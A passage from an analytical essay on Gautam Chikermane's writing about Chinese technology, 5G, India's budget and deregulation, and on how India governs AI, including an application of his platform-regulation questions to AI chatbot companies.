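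India also launched 5G late, in October 2022, more than three years after South Korea. This fits his advice not to rush, but foreign companies supplied most of the equipment. BSNL did not open a national 4G network built with Indian technology until September 2025. His confidence that India could develop its own equipment now looks justified, but so does the Takshashila analysts' view that India could not have it ready for the 5G launch.

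### China, America and Europe

Chikermane widened his case against Chinese technology during 2020. In the Observer Research Foundation's *Ban on 118 apps is a wall against Chinese digital contagion* (2020), he called the app bans a "vaccination" and wrote, without citing evidence, that the apps had been stealing Indians' data. By November India had banned 267 apps, including a business tool from Alibaba and a lesbian social network. His 2019 reasoning applies less well to these, since a user can delete an app in seconds and few apps are critical infrastructure. He had also been reluctant in 2019 to tell other countries what to do about Huawei, but in the Observer Research Foundation's *India's score of banned Chinese apps* (2020) he wrote that the world "must now follow" India.

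In *India's Grand Strategy* (Chikermane, 2024), he fits this into a broader theory, accusing China of turning telecoms, technology and critical materials into weapons in pursuit of world domination. He expects the threat to last because he dismisses predictions that China's economy will soon collapse. He calls India's growing trade with China "a strategic incongruity". Technology is one of four pillars of the strategy he proposes for India, alongside security, the economy and resources. He would rename the Cabinet Committee on Security the Cabinet Committee on Grand Strategy and have every important ministry, including information technology, align its work with the strategy.

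The United States is a partner in this plan, along with Russia, but he doesn't trust it completely. He describes its outlook as "me-first" and considers its military aid to Pakistan and economic support for China its two greatest strategic errors. He does not hold American suppliers to the legal test he applies to Huawei, though American agencies have also obtained data from technology companies. He assumes that democratic scrutiny justifies the different treatment. He criticizes American companies for defying Indian authority, as in the 2021 essay on Twitter, but treats Chinese companies as instruments of an enemy state.

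He sees Europe mainly as a weak link. He writes that it is "addicted to China for markets and manufacturing" and leaves its security to the United States, and he wants India to persuade Germany and France to change course. In these works, he does not discuss Europe's influence as a regulator of technology or compare the AI rules of the European Union, the United States and China.

In 2025 he wrote about trade and the great powers. The Observer Research Foundation lists his April essay, *New Impossibilities in an Impossible World*, under great-power dynamics, American foreign policy, economic diplomacy and Trump's tariffs. In October he published a commentary titled *Oceans Are Getting Roiled While the Fabric of World Trade Gets Tattered*.

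Chikermane praises the African Union's admission to the G20, the group of large economies, because it gives a voice to a continent of 1.2 billion people. He rejects a "world order" that ranks nations and wants a more equal arrangement, through either a reformed United Nations or a new body. He doesn't say what technology rules such a body should write.

Chikermane makes his most specific proposal on international technology rules in the 2019 paper, where he complains that American and Chinese firms dominate the writing of 5G standards, the technical specifications that let different companies' equipment work together. He wants "the 5G have-nots" to be heard and standards to suit India's scattered villages, many with little infrastructure. But influence over standards comes largely from patents, engineers and technical contributions, and he had already shown that Huawei led the world in patents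 and contributions. India would need to build up its own research to gain similar influence, which gives his case for indigenisation a purpose beyond replacing Chinese equipment.

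## What has he said about AI, digital public infrastructure, jobs and growth?

Chikermane has written a good deal about growth but very little about AI. ORF has labelled two of his essays as AI, one from 2020 and one from 2025, and neither title is about regulation. His outlook for the world economy in 2024 and his verdict on India's 2025 budget don't mention AI.

### AI, 2020 to 2026

The Observer Research Foundation published the earlier essay, *Supreme Court embraces AI to deliver 21st century process reforms*, on 20 May 2020 and filed it under law and justice. Its title presents AI as a way to make the state work better. India's courts have a backlog of tens of millions of cases, and a business that waits years for a judgment can't rely on its contracts, so the subject is a natural one for an economist interested in reform.

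The courts have since gone much further. A note from the government's Press Information Bureau describes AI transcription and translation in the Supreme Court and several high courts, along with SUPACE, a research tool for judges. Draft regulations now set limits on such tools. They start from the principle of "human primacy", that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it, according to The Northlines, an Indian newspaper. Under the draft, court staff must check all AI output, and a judge cannot blame a wrong decision on facts that an AI system invented.

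Regulations from the Calcutta High Court provide for committees of judges to oversee AI and for audits of its use. They separate judging from "administrative" work, which includes scheduling and listing cases. The separation may be hard to maintain, because the official or program that lists cases also determines how long each litigant waits.

In a December 2023 forecast for ORF Middle East, *In 2024, an increasingly volatile world will define the state of the global economy*, Chikermane names four forces that would shape the year: war, inflation, interest rates and the effort to depend less on China. He does not include AI, although ChatGPT had launched a year earlier and investment in AI was already lifting American share prices.

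The essay that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) files under AI is *Surviving Disruption: Risk is the New Reward*, of 19 April 2025. Only the Hindi translation, published two days later, has the AI label. ORF lists the English version under Trump's trade policy, so the "disruption" of the title is probably the upheaval in world trade after Trump's tariff announcements that month. Chikermane's biography for the Delphi Economic Forum, a conference in Greece ten days earlier, supports this reading, as it describes him as someone who tracks "disruption in the rules based international order". The label is therefore only weak evidence that he has expressed a view on AI, and it is no evidence of a view on regulating it.

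Chikermane's colleagues at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) do most of its writing on AI. ORF had 314 items on the subject by mid-January 2026, and Chikermane wrote none of the latest 28, which cover about two months. His colleagues wrote about election campaigns, warfare and data centres' water use, and ORF's president, Samir Saran, wrote about India's opportunities beyond chips and data centres.

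### How he thinks India can grow

Two of his books place growth in a longer history. The subtitle of *Reform Nation* runs from the "constraints" of P.V. Narasimha Rao to the "convictions" of Narendra Modi. Rao's reforms came when India had almost run out of foreign currency, so the subtitle contrasts reform under pressure with reform by choice. *India 2030*, the collection he edited, is subtitled *The Rise of a Rajasic Nation*, from *rajas*, the quality of energy and restless action in Indian philosophy. The other essays in that book are by different contributors, and their forecasts are not his.

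Chikermane applies his economics to specific policies in *Budget 2025* (2025), an essay the Observer Research Foundation published on budget day. The government had just raised the income below which people pay no income tax to 1.2 million rupees a year, leaving people who earn 100,000 rupees a month with up to 80,000 more a year. He reasons that households will either spend the money, which raises demand, or save it, which gives banks and markets more to lend to business. He notes that shares in consumer goods companies rose 2.9 per cent that day while the main indices stayed flat. That rise reflects investors' expectations rather than actual household behaviour.

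He also wants the government to borrow less. The deficit had fallen from 9.2 per cent of national output in the pandemic budget of 2020 to 4.8 per cent, with 4.4 per cent planned for the following year. Interest makes up 20 per cent of spending, and he wants the government to spend less on interest and pensions because their combined cost is growing faster than the total budget.

He would pay for the tax cut, which cost about 1 trillion rupees, by pursuing people who pay no income tax. He counts 98 million households earning between 500,000 and 3 million rupees, of which only 15 million pay income tax. He assumes the rest owe as much on average as those who pay, which gives 7.8 trillion rupees of missing tax, and he adds 23.4 trillion from the rich.

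These sums are not credible. Together they come to about 60 per cent of the budget and nearly three times what individuals pay in income tax, by his own figures. Many of the 83 million households owe no income tax. By his own account, people earning up to 700,000 rupees had been exempt since 2023, and the budget he was praising exempted many more. His claim that better enforcement could "more than" cover the cost of tax relief depends on this calculation, though the case for the relief itself does not.

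Chikermane thinks deregulation would do more than any other step to speed up growth, but he found almost none in the budget, even though the government's annual Economic Survey had recommended it the day before. The budget proposed only to decriminalise another 100 provisions of business law, which he called "insignificant" compared with the 5,126 clauses in central law that he thought still carried prison terms. He blamed officials for delaying and for leaving bureaucrats with the power to "extort from entrepreneurs". He and Agrawal made the same argument in 2022, that a factory owner with less to fear from inspectors puts more money and time into the business.

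Parliament later did better than he expected, decriminalising 717 provisions in the 2026 Act, seven times the number he had dismissed. Even if all of them carried prison terms, they would make up about 14 per cent of his total, so his complaint about scale still partly holds.

His view of jobs follows from the same concern with the costs of doing business. In the 2023 forecast, ORF Middle East carried his warning that high interest rates would push banks towards large, safe borrowers, causing small firms to close or sell up and unemployment to rise. A 2018 commentary listed by the Observer Research Foundation is titled *NITI Aayog's strategy document: Status quo on land, labour laws won't help*. Indian reformers usually argue that strict labour laws keep firms small. Until the new labour codes took effect, a factory with 100 workers needed official permission to dismiss any of them, which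 gave its owner a reason to stop hiring at 99. The codes raise that threshold to 300.

He predicted that India's economy would overtake Japan's and Germany's by 2025, but it did not overtake Germany's. He correctly predicted that China would slow down without collapsing.

He discusses technology mainly as a security issue, as in the Huawei paper. In the budget essay, he does not present AI or any other technology as a source of higher productivity. Yet the budget included 5 billion rupees for a centre on AI in education, and the Economic Survey he cites on deregulation had a chapter on AI and work, which warned that India was exposed to automation because many of its workers were in lower-value services. Automation matters for his argument because cheaper credit and lighter labour law would do less for employment if companies could expand by using software instead of hiring.

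He appears to have published no sustained argument on DPI. He would favour parts of it, since a payment system that works without an official's approval removes one opportunity for a bribe. DPI would also put more of the economy on systems that the state controls or supervises, and he has accepted such state involvement where he sees a threat to security. Both points are inferences from his other work.

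### How India governs AI

India has no general law on AI. In early 2024, Google's Gemini model gave an answer about whether Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the answer broke the 2021 platform rules. On 1 March the information technology ministry then told companies to get its permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

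The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released in November 2025, take a lighter approach. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them around seven principles. Under one, "innovation over restraint", India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. The others include fairness, accountability and systems that people can understand. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet. It expected existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime to deal with most harms, and recommended changes where they fall short.

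The guidelines are not binding. They provide for a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it and a safety institute to test systems. The drafting committee also proposed using DPI to spread AI, and it wanted a national database of AI incidents so that regulators could learn which harms occur in India before writing rules about them.

India took a similar position internationally when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain began this series of meetings in 2023 with a focus on extreme risks from advanced models. The Indian government organised its summit around "people, planet and progress" and gave more attention to access and development. The participants produced a voluntary declaration but no binding rules.

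Regulation under existing law can still be strict, however. The government imposed compulsory AI labels without a new statute, and they came into force while the summit was still under way. A company in India may therefore face voluntary principles on how it builds a model and a three-hour deadline for removing content someone makes with it.

Three of Chikermane's ORF colleagues, Samir Saran, Anulekha Nandi and Sameer Patil, proposed a risk-based framework in 2024. Under risk-based regulation, a company's duties increase with the harm its system could do. A program that recommends films would face few duties, while one that screens loan applicants might need testing, records and a way for people to appeal. The guidelines include part of this idea. The committee recommended assessing risks specific to India and matching liability to them, but the guidelines leave most precautions to companies.

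Existing law usually gives people a remedy after they suffer harm, and a rejected borrower may never learn that an AI system made the decision. A risk-based framework can require checks before harm occurs, but an official has to decide which systems count as high-risk and keep revising the list as the technology changes. Chikermane criticises this sort of discretion in business law.

### His five questions, put to an AI company

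The questions he asked about Twitter in 2021 can also be asked of a company that offers a general-purpose AI model, one that handles many kinds of task. Applying them to AI is an inference from that essay, not a position he has taken. Suppose a user in India asks a foreign company's chatbot whether the document Sambit Patra posted in 2021 was genuine, and the chatbot replies that it was a forgery.

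Chikermane's choice between media company and platform doesn't fit this case well. Twitter put a label on something Patra had written, but the chatbot composed the accusation itself. India's guidelines acknowledge that it is unclear how the law on intermediaries applies to systems that generate content. By Chikermane's test, the AI company looks more like a media company, which would make it answerable for libel. But a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, and nobody at the AI company reads each reply. A court would have to judge how carefully the company trained and tested the model.

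The duty he would place on platforms to carry all lawful opinions doesn't transfer to chatbots either, because people don't submit opinions to a chatbot for publication. The nearest equivalent would be a duty to explain each side's case fairly. That demands more of a company than leaving a post alone, because the company has to get its model to write the case.

His worry about interference in elections does apply to chatbots, and may be harder to act on there. Everyone could see Twitter's label and argue about it, but a chatbot answers in private and may word its answers differently for each user, so a consistent slant could go unnoticed. Researchers can look for one by asking the same political questions many times and comparing the replies. They would still need to separate deliberate manipulation from error, which Chikermane's essay doesn't do. The Gemini affair suggests that ministers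 may not wait for such evidence when an answer offends them.

Starting from the interests of citizens makes as much sense for AI as for platforms, but someone still has to rank those interests when they conflict. The user wants a direct answer, Patra wants protection from a false accusation, and voters want accurate information from a source that no party controls.

The choice between rules and principles carries over best to AI. Chikermane thought detailed rules were unworkable for the posts on a large platform, and a model can produce an even wider range of text. Developers also replace their models every few months. A broad duty of care suits a model's answers, while specific rules can require the developer to test models before release, keep records and report serious incidents. He and Agrawal recommended a similar mixture for business law.

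The answer to his last question, whether the service is a private or a public good, depends on how people use the model. A chatbot that competes with several others is an ordinary product. If banks, hospitals and welfare offices all built their services on one model, its owner would have some of the power he feared in Twitter, and a failure in the model would affect them all.

His remedy, a compliance officer who answers to an outside body, might do more good in an AI company than at Twitter, because the officer could examine test results before a release instead of arguing over a label afterwards. The officer would need technical staff and access to the model, and a foreign developer could avoid both requirements by staying out of India. Some developers also let anyone download their models, so an Indian business can adapt one and run it on its own computers, where the developer's officer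 would have no control over its answers.
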